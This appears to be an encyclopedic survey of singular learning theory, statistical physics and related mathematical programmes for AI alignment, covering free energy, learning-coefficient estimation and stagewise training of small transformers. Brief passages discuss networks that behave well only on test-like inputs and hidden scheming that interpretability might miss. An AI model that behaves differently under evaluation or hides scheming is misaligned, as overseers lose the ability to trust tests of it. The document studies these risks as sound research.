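# Physics and mathematics approaches to the theoretical foundations of AI alignment

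## What these theories try to explain, and the ideas they share

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by an automatic process called training. Developers choose the data, the architecture and the training procedure, but they do not write the resulting program, and nobody can yet determine everything the network will do by examining its parameters. AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want it to do. Several research programmes approach this problem with tools from physics and mathematics. They include singular learning theory (a branch of statistics that uses algebraic geometry), statistical physics and its method of renormalisation, computational mechanics (the part of physics that studies how to predict random processes), learning theory and formal proof. All of them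 seek a mathematical basis for judging whether a network that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere.

### Why training leaves behaviour open

Most alignment methods in use change what a neural network learns from. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a general model further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the model then learns to produce answers that the second network scores highly. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) points out that these are ordinary deep-learning techniques with different data. Reinforcement learning yields a better-behaved assistant when the reward is based on human preferences, and a reasoning model when it comes from an automatic checker of mathematics or code.

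This control is indirect. Training data constrain a network's outputs on the training examples, but many different parameter settings can meet that constraint equally well, which is called underspecification. Suppose that every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass. A network that detects the animal's shape and one that detects the grass will score alike on those photographs but disagree about a cow on a beach. Alignment researchers worry about a similar case, in which one network behaves well in general, another behaves well only on inputs that resemble tests, and both score the same on the tests. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trace such differences to the networks' internal computation and conclude that evaluation alone cannot give assurance about a widely deployed system.

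### Three separate questions

Discussions of this subject often conflate three questions about a trained network. The first is what it has learned, meaning the internal computation that produces its outputs. The second is how it will generalise, meaning how it will behave on inputs that were absent from its training. The third is what anyone can guarantee about it with a proof that covers every situation in some stated class.

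Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A researcher may work out exactly how a network adds two numbers and learn nothing about its medical advice. A formula may predict the network's average error on new data even if no one knows the mechanism, and that average is little help with a disastrous answer that occurs once in ten million queries. A guarantee can hold even if no one understands how the network works inside, for instance when a separate program checks each proposed action against a formal rule and blocks the ones that fail.

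Classical statistics mostly studies generalisation to new examples from the same source as the training data, and most of the theorems concern that case. Alignment researchers worry more about generalisation to deployment, where the inputs may come from a different source. A theorem about the first case does not apply to the second without further argument.

### The loss landscape and the posterior

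The loss measures how badly a network does on its training data. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the word that actually came next, averaged over the training examples. The loss landscape is the loss $L_n(w)$ on $n$ examples as a function of all the network's parameters $w$. It can be pictured as terrain in which position is a choice of parameters and height is the loss, although the landscape of a large network has billions of horizontal directions instead of two.

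Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to reduce the loss. The algorithm picks a small random batch of examples, computes the direction in parameter space in which the loss on that batch rises fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way. It repeats this many thousands of times, with a new batch each time. Because the batches differ, the parameters follow a noisy path, and mathematicians have found it hard to say in general where that path ends.

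Many theorists therefore study an idealised learner in place of SGD. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability distribution over parameters before any data arrive, and reweights each $w$ by the probability that it gives to the data. Since $L_n(w)$ is an average of minus log-probabilities, multiplying it by $n$ gives minus the log-probability of the whole data set (for independent examples), and the reweighting factor is $e^{-nL_n(w)}$. The result is the posterior:

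$$p(w \mid \text{data}) = \frac{1}{Z_n}\, e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w), \qquad Z_n = \int e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

Nobody trains a large network this way, because the integral is far too hard to compute. Hoogland presents the Bayesian learner as a model of SGD whose predictions researchers must check on networks trained with SGD.

### The dictionary from physics

The formula for the posterior matches the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics if loss is treated as energy and the sample size $n$ as inverse temperature. Under the Boltzmann distribution, a physical system in contact with surroundings at temperature $T$ occupies a state of energy $E$ with probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) uses this correspondence and multiplies $n$ by an extra factor $\beta$, which lets the temperature be set by hand. At $\beta = 1$ the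 distribution is the ordinary posterior.

| Statistical physics | Learning |
|---|---|
| State of the system | Setting of the parameters, $w$ |
| Energy | Loss, $L_n(w)$ |
| Inverse temperature, $1/T$ | Sample size, $n$ (or $n\beta$) |
| Boltzmann distribution | Posterior |
| Entropy | Logarithm of the volume of parameters in a region |
| Free energy | Minus the logarithm of a region's total posterior weight |
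| Phase transition | Switch of the posterior from one region to another |
| Susceptibility: response of, say, magnetisation to an applied field | Response of a posterior average to a small shift in the training data |

(Physicists usually multiply the free energy by the temperature. Learning theorists leave that factor out, and they often leave out the constant $Z_n$ as well, since it is the same for every region.)

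Free energy is the most useful entry, because it shows why the lowest point of the landscape need not win. Consider two basins with flat floors and steep walls. Basin $U$ is wide and basin $V$ is narrow: under the prior, $U$ has 1,000 times the volume of $V$. The floor of $V$ is slightly deeper, with a loss lower by 0.01. The posterior weight of a flat basin is its volume times $e^{-nL}$, so its free energy is

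$$F = nL - \log(\text{volume}),$$

and the odds in favour of $U$ are $1000\,e^{-0.01n}$. With 200 examples the odds are about 135 to 1 for the wide basin, even though it fits the data worse. They are even at about 690 examples. With 1,200 examples they are about 160 to 1 for the narrow one.

The changeover resembles a first-order phase transition, such as the melting of ice, in which a system jumps between two quite different states at a critical temperature. It is sharper than these small numbers suggest, because volumes in a space of many dimensions can differ by enormous factors. The odds pass from 100 to 1 one way to 100 to 1 the other within about 920 examples, however large the difference in volume. If the ratio of the volumes were $e^{1000}$, the crossing would come at 100,000 examples, and the switch would take less than one per cent of that number.

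Real basins rarely have flat floors, so as $n$ grows, parameters slightly above the minimum lose weight and the basin's effective volume shrinks. Singular learning theory describes this shrinkage with a single exponent, the learning coefficient, which is lower for basins that are wide or simple in the theory's sense. The trade-off between fit and volume still holds.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw a warning for alignment from it. Let $V$ be the behaviour that the developers intended, including its exceptions and fine distinctions, and let $U$ be a cruder rule that agrees with $V$ almost everywhere. At a finite sample size, the posterior can favour $U$ even if $V$ is the unique best fit to the data. Applying this argument to practice requires two assumptions. The first is that good behaviour is the more complex solution, which is plausible for a detailed code of conduct but which no one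 has measured. The second is that SGD behaves like the posterior, with more training steps standing in for more data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD need not find the parameters of highest posterior probability. In support of the second assumption, they cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues on transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained on small regression problems. Training runs first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complex one, in the order that the theory predicts. In that case the simple solution generalised and the complex one had memorised the training problems, so a preference for simplicity can also help developers.

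### Circuits and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer trained networks by studying their parts, whereas free energy describes whole regions of parameter space. Researchers look for circuits, which are sets of network components that together carry out a particular computation, and they test for them by intervening on the network. For example, a language model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A researcher can replace one component's activity on this sentence with its activity on a sentence with different names, and see whether the answer changes. One can also ablate a component, by switching it off or fixing its output at its average value. If the answer depends on a handful of components and stays the same when the rest are removed, those components are a candidate circuit for the task. Correlation would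 not be enough evidence, since a component may carry information that no later part of the network uses. *Interpretability through two lenses* compares this work to a biologist's mapping of cellular pathways, and recommends that researchers also look for general principles that hold across many networks, as physicists do.

### Where the ideas came from, and who holds them

Physicists began to treat neural networks as statistical systems in the 1980s. John Hopfield described a network memory with an energy function in 1982. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky then used methods from the theory of spin glasses (disordered magnets) to calculate how much such a memory could hold, and Elizabeth Gardner computed the volume of parameters that fits a given set of examples. *Statistical physics for ambitious interpretability*, from Principles of Intelligence, describes an April 2026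 workshop where Sompolinsky traced the development from spin glasses to language models. In statistics, Sumio Watanabe spent more than two decades developing singular learning theory for models in which different parameters give the same function. His work reached alignment researchers as a group at a two-week summit in June 2023. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023), which announced the summit, presented the theory as a way to understand what happens during learning.

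Timaeus followed in October 2023, with the mathematician Daniel Murfet as research director and Jesse Hoogland as executive director. Its central claim is that the geometry of the loss landscape links training data to internal structure and to generalisation. In its first progress report, Timaeus listed two open questions about the theory: whether anyone could estimate its main quantities at sufficient scale, and whether its predictions held for realistic models.

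Much of this group now works at Resolution, the affiliation Murfet and George Wang give on their 2026 paper. Resolution is a nonprofit that brings together researchers from Timaeus and from the Alignment Team of the UK's AI Security Institute. Geoffrey Irving, previously the institute's chief scientist, leads it. It launched as Sequent but changed its name after finding that a formal-verification startup was already using that one, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), Resolution was founded in June 2026, and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed the $160 million in July. About a third of the money depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution. The organisation pursues both a better scientific understanding of deep learning and asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that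 a training method reaches a tolerably low rate of unsafe behaviour given enough data and training. It does not expect to prove such guarantees for neural networks as they are, so its theorems will make assumptions about the training process, and its experimenters will try to bring practice closer to those assumptions.

Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, relies more directly on statistical physics. Its *Introducing PIRAMID* describes a research division with teams for learning theory under Dmitry Vaintrob, interpretability tools under Andrew Mack and synthetic data under Ari Brill. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes borrowing from renormalisation, which replaces a detailed description with a coarser one and tracks which quantities still matter. The aim is to build interpretability tools with bounds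 on the error from the detail they discard. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, the founders of Simplex, start from the data. They use computational mechanics to work out what a good predictor must keep track of, then look for it inside the network. Filan (2024) interviewed them about the approach in *36*, and Astera's *AI Safety* lists Simplex as Astera's largest effort in the field.

Other groups start with the guarantee they want. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use a network's parameters to estimate how often it will fail catastrophically, without waiting for a failure to appear in a sample. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back as its executive director in 2026, says the plan depends on two bets. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has an explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is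 tractable. Vanessa Kosoy is building a mathematical theory of agents from learning theory. One goal, stated in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, is a formal proof that an alignment protocol works under clearly stated assumptions. Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero wants to avoid bad goals by building a predictor that has no goals, and its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for such a system. In 2024, Bengio, David Dalrymple, Stuart Russell and others gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to designs in which a verifier checks a system against a formal model of the world and a formal statement of what counts as safe.

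Sceptics have differing views. Some expect the empirical methods that have worked so far to keep working, while others think a deep understanding of networks is out of reach and would put the effort into safeguards around deployed systems. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where it can measure progress with practical tests, and has urged other researchers to do the same. Other objections concern particular programmes. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one critic doubted that a search for explanations could reliably detect hidden scheming, since scheming may contribute nothing to the performance being explained. A researcher who had since returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the group now had much clearer answers to most such questions, though the answers were not necessarily more comforting.

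## Singular learning theory: how the shape of the loss favours some solutions

Sumio Watanabe's theory gives the rate at which a basin's effective volume shrinks as data accumulate. This rate depends on the geometry around each solution, and for neural networks it can be far lower than classical statistics predicts.

### Regular and singular models

A statistical model assigns a probability distribution to each setting $w$ of its $d$ parameters. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) follows Watanabe in calling a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the distribution responds to small changes in the parameters, and if it is positive definite, a small move in any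 direction changes the distribution to first order.

Fitting a straight line to scattered points is a regular problem, because any change of slope or intercept gives a different line. With enough data, the posterior of a regular model is approximately a single Gaussian around the best parameters, and it narrows as more data arrive. Many standard theorems of statistics depend on this behaviour.

Neural networks fail the first condition in several ways. A ReLU unit passes on its input when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so doubling the weights into the unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights also leaves the output unchanged. These symmetries hold at every point of parameter space. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) lists others that hold only at certain points. If all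 the weights out of a unit are zero, the weights into it can take any value. If two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. If a unit never activates on the data, its outgoing weights have no effect.

A degeneracy is any such freedom to vary the parameters without changing the function. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet describes the symmetries that hold everywhere as the boring kind. If they were the only degeneracies, a theorist could factor them out and return to classical methods. The theory is interesting because different solutions have different amounts and kinds of degeneracy, which reflect how they model the data.

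### The learning coefficient

Take a solution $w^*$ at a local minimum of the loss $L(w)$, where $L$ is the average over all possible data. Choose a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, this volume follows the law

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

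The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient of $w^*$. The whole number $m$, the multiplicity, controls a secondary logarithmic correction, which disappears when $m = 1$, as is often the case. Halving the tolerance then divides the volume by $2^{\lambda}$, so $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters to within half the error. A low $\lambda$ means that a large volume of parameters near the solution still meets a strict tolerance.

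Small cases show what the exponent captures. In each, the loss is zero at its minimum.

- **Loss $w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$.** The parameters within tolerance fill a ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, whose volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. Hence $\lambda = d/2$. Every regular model looks like this near its minimum, up to a stretching of the axes.
- **Loss $(u+v)^2$.** Only the sum of the two parameters matters. Within any bounded region, the parameters within tolerance form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Hence $\lambda = 1/2$, although a regular model with two parameters would have $\lambda = 1$.
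- **Loss $u^4$.** The single parameter has no freedom to move at zero loss, but the bottom of the valley is very flat. The condition $u^4 < \varepsilon$ allows an interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. Counting the free directions would miss this.
- **Loss $u^2v^2$.** This is the loss, up to a constant, of the smallest two-layer linear network, with output $vux$, when the correct output is always zero. The loss vanishes along both axes, which cross at the origin. Within the unit square, the area where $uv < \sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon})$. Hence $\lambda = 1/2$, and the extra logarithm at the crossing gives $m = 2$.

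For more complicated losses, the general method uses resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees a change of coordinates, valid piece by piece, that turns the excess loss into a product of powers $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$ and scales volumes by a factor that behaves like $u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}$. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$ over all the coordinates and pieces. The loss $u^4$ already has the required form, with $k = 2$ and $h = 0$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. For $u^2 + v^2$, the substitution $v = ut$ gives $u^2(1+t^2)$ with a volume factor of $u$, so $k = 1$, $h = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, which agrees with $d/2$. The formula implies that $\lambda$ is always rational. Finding the right coordinates is so laborious that Hitchcock and Hoogland call exact computation intractable in general.

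The learning coefficient $\lambda$ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states this for analytic changes. Older measures of a minimum's flatness that rely on the curvature of the loss lack this property, because rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit changes the curvature but not the function the network computes. Unlike $d/2$, the learning coefficient also depends on the data, so one network can have different coefficients on different tasks. Watanabe's original, global coefficient is the smallest local coefficient among the parameters of lowest loss.

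Lau and colleagues caution that $\lambda$ measures how complex a solution is for a particular model to represent, and whether it also measures simplicity in any wider sense is disputed.

### From volume to free energy

The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its posterior weight, and the volume law is enough to work out its form. Let $m = 1$, and divide the region around $w^*$ into thin layers according to their excess loss $\varepsilon$. The layer between $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon + d\varepsilon$ has a volume proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}d\varepsilon$, and the data multiply its weight by $e^{-nL(w^*)}e^{-n\varepsilon}$. Adding up the layers gives

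$$e^{-nL(w^*)}\int_0^\infty e^{-n\varepsilon}\,\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}\,d\varepsilon \;=\; e^{-nL(w^*)}\,\Gamma(\lambda)\,n^{-\lambda},$$

where $\Gamma(\lambda)$ does not depend on $n$. Minus the logarithm of this is $nL(w^*) + \lambda\log n$ plus a constant.

The derivation replaces the loss on an actual sample with the average over all possible data. The harder part of Watanabe's theorem shows that random variation in the sample does not spoil the result. The full free energy formula is

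$$F_n = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

Here $L_n(w^*)$ is the solution's average loss on the $n$ training examples, and $O_p(1)$ is a random remainder that stays bounded as $n$ grows. For a regular model, $\lambda = d/2$, and the first two terms become $nL_n + \tfrac{d}{2}\log n$, known as the Bayesian information criterion. Statisticians use it to choose between separate models, penalizing each for its number of parameters.

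Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, apply the formula to two solutions $A$ and $B$ within a single network. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives the logarithm of the posterior odds:

$$\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \approx n\,(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n .$$

Suppose $A$'s loss is 0.001 higher than $B$'s, but its learning coefficient is 5 lower. The log odds in favour of $A$ are then $-0.001n + 5\ln n$. With 10,000 examples they are about $-10 + 46 = 36$, so the odds are more than $10^{15}$ to 1 in favour of $A$, even though it fits the data worse. The two terms cancel at about 54,500 examples. With 100,000 examples the log odds are about $-42$, and $B$ has practically all the weight.

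Near the balance point, the odds shift from 100 to 1 in favour of one solution to 100 to 1 in favour of the other within about 10,000 examples. The exact position of the switch depends on terms the calculation leaves out. If the bounded remainders of the two solutions differed by 5, the switch would move by about 5,500 examples. The formula therefore predicts which solution is eventually favoured more reliably than it predicts when the switch happens.

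If two solutions have the same loss, the first term vanishes and the odds are roughly $n$ raised to the difference in $\lambda$. With a difference of 5 and 1,000 examples, the odds are about $10^{15}$ to 1 in favour of the solution with the lower $\lambda$. Watanabe calls this preference internal model selection. The posterior weights regions of one model much as the Bayesian information criterion ranks separate models. The preference follows from Bayes' rule and the volume of each region, without an added penalty for complexity.

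Murfet illustrates this process with a loss landscape of ten parameters. Near the deepest minimum, the loss is a sum of ten squares, so $\lambda = 5$. Near a slightly higher minimum it is a sum of nine squares, so $\lambda = 4.5$, and near a still higher one it is a sum of eight, so $\lambda = 4$. As the data accumulate, the posterior can move from the eight-square solution towards the ten-square one, which is more complex but more accurate. It jumps between distant parts of the landscape, whereas the posterior of a regular model is a single peak that steadily narrows.

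### What the theorem assumes

Watanabe's formula applies in the limit where the number of examples grows without bound while the number of parameters stays fixed. Critics dispute how much researchers can learn from this limit about networks with billions of parameters. Murfet concedes in the interview that the lower-order terms could prevent the predicted jumps even in small systems, so researchers have to look for the jumps in experiments.

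The standard proof also requires independent examples from one source, a bounded parameter space and a log-likelihood that is an analytic function of the parameters, meaning it equals a convergent power series around each point. Another condition, relatively finite variance, requires among other things that all the best parameters give the same distribution. It holds if some setting of the network reproduces the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this condition is for real data. They add that the local version of the formula requires $w^*$ to be at least as degenerate as any equally good solution nearby.

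The largest gap is still between the Bayesian learner and SGD. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between the two a hypothesis with some theoretical and empirical support, and Murfet says in the interview that no rigorous argument yet justifies treating training steps as a stand-in for more data.

### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

No one can measure volumes directly in a space of a million dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead estimate $\lambda$ by disturbing the trained parameters at random and recording how much the loss rises. The disturbances follow a modified posterior centred on the solution:

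$$p(w \mid w^*,\beta,\gamma) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$

The distribution is "tempered", because $\beta$ sets the temperature, and "localised", because the second term acts as a spring that pulls the parameters back towards $w^*$ with strength $\gamma$. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\bigr),$$

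where the expectation is the average over this distribution.

The volume law explains why this works. If the layer at excess loss $\varepsilon$ has volume proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$ and each point in it has weight $e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$, the average excess loss over all layers is exactly $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying by $n\beta$ recovers $\lambda$. This is related to the equipartition theorem in physics, which says that each quadratic direction of motion has, on average, half a unit of thermal energy. A regular model has $d$ such directions, so $\lambda = d/2$.

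Lau and colleagues set the inverse temperature $\beta$ to $1/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Watanabe proved in 2013 that at this temperature the average of $nL_n(w)$ matches the free energy in its leading terms. For a million examples, $\beta$ is about 0.072 and $n\beta$ about 72,400, so a network with $\lambda = 1000$ should show an average rise in loss of about 0.014. Later work often uses other values because the sampling is better behaved, as Chen and Murfet (2025) explain in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. Watanabe's theorem still applies if $\beta$ is a constant multiple of $1/\log n$. Chen and Murfet also show, under certain assumptions, that estimates are insensitive to sufficiently weak patterns in the data. They compare $\beta$ to a dial that sets the resolution at which the estimate measures the loss landscape.

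If the **spring** ($\gamma$) is too weak, the parameters may move into a neighbouring region of lower loss, and the estimate can be negative. If it is too strong, it overwhelms the influence of the loss, and the estimate no longer reflects the landscape. Lau and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10 for difficult cases. The theory defines the local coefficient within a ball with a hard boundary. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the spring gives the same answer under suitable conditions on $\gamma$.

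The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. From the current parameters $w$, each step moves by

$$\Delta w = \frac{s}{2}\bigl[-n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w) + \gamma\,(w^*-w)\bigr] + \text{Gaussian noise of variance } s,$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on a small random batch and $s$ is the step size. A step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training. A researcher starts at $w^*$, takes thousands of steps, discards those before the loss has levelled off, and averages the loss over the rest. The step size needs the most care. If it is too small, the parameters do not spread out fully and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the calculation fail altogether.

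Researchers often want to track $\lambda$ during training, when the network has not yet reached a minimum and $L_n(w^*)$ is a doubtful baseline. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) works out the extreme case of a slope with no curvature, where the formula gives a negative number whose size depends on how far the spring lets the parameters stray. Imai (2019) proposed using the variance of the loss instead of its average. Under the same volume law, $(n\beta)^2$ times the variance also equals $\lambda$, without needing a baseline.

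The variance also has problems. Random batches add noise to each measured loss, and Cai estimates that this noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance at one point in the training of small networks on images of handwritten digits. Cai measures the noise by evaluating the same parameters on several batches, then subtracts it. A slope in the loss still adds to the corrected variance, by an amount that depends on the spring.

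### The deep linear network benchmark

Deep linear networks provide a large-scale test case for an estimator, because the correct answer is known. A deep linear network only multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, so it computes the same function as a single matrix. Its loss landscape is still highly degenerate, because inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers changes the weights but not their product.

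Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the global learning coefficient $\lambda$ of these networks in 2024. When the layers have width 100 and the target function is always zero, adding layers makes the solution more degenerate even as the number of parameters rises. One layer has 10,000 parameters and $\lambda = 5000$, the regular value. Two layers have 20,000 parameters and $\lambda = 3750$. Ten layers have 100,000 parameters and $\lambda = 2750$, whereas a regular model of that size would have $\lambda = 50{,}000$.

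Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with Aoyagi's formula for random networks of about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and found close agreement across the range. A weakness of the comparison is that the formula gives the smallest coefficient among all perfect solutions, while the random solutions in the experiment could have had larger ones.

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity in their 2025 benchmark by constructing solutions whose local coefficients they could calculate exactly. They built the most degenerate solutions, which they call special, in networks of about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. They also built more typical, generic solutions, but only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because the exact calculation is too slow for larger ones. Each estimate used a million examples, $\beta = 1/\log n$, $\gamma = 1$ and 50,000 sampling steps, the first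 90% of which let the loss settle.

They tested five sampling methods and measured the relative error, $(\lambda - \hat\lambda)/\lambda$. Every method had an average error close to zero at some step size, but with plain SGLD a significant fraction of the runs broke down at those step sizes. Two variants that adapt each parameter's step to the size of its recent gradients, as the training algorithms RMSProp and Adam do, performed better on the special solutions. Both gave accurate estimates over a wider range of step sizes and with less scatter, although their lead was narrower at 100 million parameters than at 10 million. They also ranked networks by $\lambda$ more accurately, which matters because many applications rely only on comparisons.

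The errors depended on the kind of solution. In the smaller networks, plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at generic solutions but consistently low ones at special solutions. The two adaptive methods gave systematically high estimates at generic solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why. They recommend the RMSProp version, partly because its failures are obvious when the step size is too large, with huge estimates and spikes in the loss. Plain SGLD can return plausible but wrong estimates without these warning signs.

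No theorem yet explains why local sampling works as well as it does. Existing proofs that SGLD converges assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows away from the solution. The loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, which violates this assumption when $N > 1$. Deep linear networks also have milder singularities than singular models in general. Their learning coefficient always equals half the number of independent directions that leave the set of perfect solutions. The loss $u^4$ has one such direction but a coefficient of $1/4$ rather than $1/2$, and the deep linear network benchmark doesn't include this kind of flatness.

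### Exact values and bounds for small networks

Other exact results mostly cover small or special models, including mixture models, Boltzmann machines and some networks with one hidden layer. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, August 2026) gives the first algorithm that finds the exact local coefficient of any polynomial in two variables. The algorithm changes coordinates repeatedly until it can read $\lambda$ off the exponents of the polynomial's terms, and the number of steps has a proved limit.

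They used it to check SGLD on small networks that apply the same two-by-two matrix at every layer and square the outputs between layers. Two parameters determine the matrix.

| Layers | Exact $\lambda$ | SGLD estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 ≈ 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 ≈ 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

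All the estimates are too low, as are those from plain SGLD at the most degenerate deep linear solutions. The percentage errors look large because $\lambda$ becomes tiny, but the absolute errors stay below 0.1. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same settings throughout, and tuning them might have reduced the errors. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about the absolute value of an SGLD estimate at a very degenerate solution.

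When the exact learning coefficient is unavailable, an upper bound on it can still limit how complex a solution is. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives such a bound for networks with a single hidden layer. The bound depends on a count of items, each with a size equal to one of the powers in the power series of the activation function, the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies. Items are counted from the smallest up, as long as their total size does not exceed the number of input weights attached to hidden units that the true function does not need. The count also cannot exceed the number of output weights on those units. Twice the learning coefficient is at most this count plus the number of parameter directions to which the function responds at first order.

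Kurumadani's bound is easy to calculate for a network with one input, one output and 100 tanh hidden units, when the target is always zero. The power series for tanh contains only odd powers, and the first ten (1, 3, 5, and so on up to 19) add up to exactly 100, the number of hidden units. No parameter has a first-order effect, so $\lambda$ is at most half the number of these powers, which is 5. The network has 200 weights, and a regular model of that size would have $\lambda = 100$. For networks with one input, the bound agrees with the exact values from earlier work. With two or more inputs it can be too high, as it is in some cases with a linear activation function.

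## Singular learning theory applied to language models, and the case for it in alignment

Errors in the absolute size of an estimated learning coefficient matter less when researchers only compare estimates made in the same way. Most work on language models does this, comparing either points in one training run or parts of one network.

### Stages in the training of a small language model

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracks the local learning coefficient throughout the training of a small transformer with about 3 million parameters. The transformer learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, scientific papers, computer code and other writing. It had two layers, each with eight attention heads, which are components that carry information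 from earlier tokens to the current one. It lacked the other kind of layer that alternates with attention in full-size language models. Other researchers had already identified circuits in networks of this design, so Hoogland, Wang and colleagues knew which circuits to look for.

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient at checkpoints from the run, smoothed the resulting curve, and treated each plateau, where the coefficient briefly stopped rising or falling, as a boundary between stages. The idea comes from the free energy formula, in which the posterior settles near one solution and later switches to another. They then used separate tests to find out what had changed within each stage.

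| Stage | Training steps | What the network acquires |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens; use of each token's position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, and with them the ability to learn from context |
| LM5 | From 17,000 | No significant change found |

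The heads that appear in LM3 and LM4 form the induction circuit, which continues patterns from earlier in the text. If "Prior Art" has occurred once and "Prior" appears again, the circuit raises the probability of "Art". A previous-token head in the first layer records the preceding token at each position. An induction head in the second layer then attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current token, and predicts the token at that position. These heads began to process shared information in LM2, before any measurable change in the network's outputs.

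The match between stages and circuits is informative because Hoogland and colleagues set the stage boundaries using only the coefficient. They found similar stages when they repeated the training from other random starting points. They still call their results case studies, and they leave open whether changes in the landscape cause changes in structure. ML Anthology's *Murfet, Daniel* lists the journal version under a milder title, with "and" in place of "drives".

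The coefficient's fall during LM3 fits the theory poorly, because the standard examples of posterior switches go from simple solutions to complex ones. A fall at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining these simplifying stages is an open problem.

### Measuring one attention head at a time

A learning coefficient for the whole network cannot show which part of it has changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore froze every parameter outside a single attention head and applied the volume law to that head's parameters, which gives the head's refined learning coefficient (*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*). They also refined the coefficient by data, for example by measuring the loss on computer code instead of the usual training mixture.

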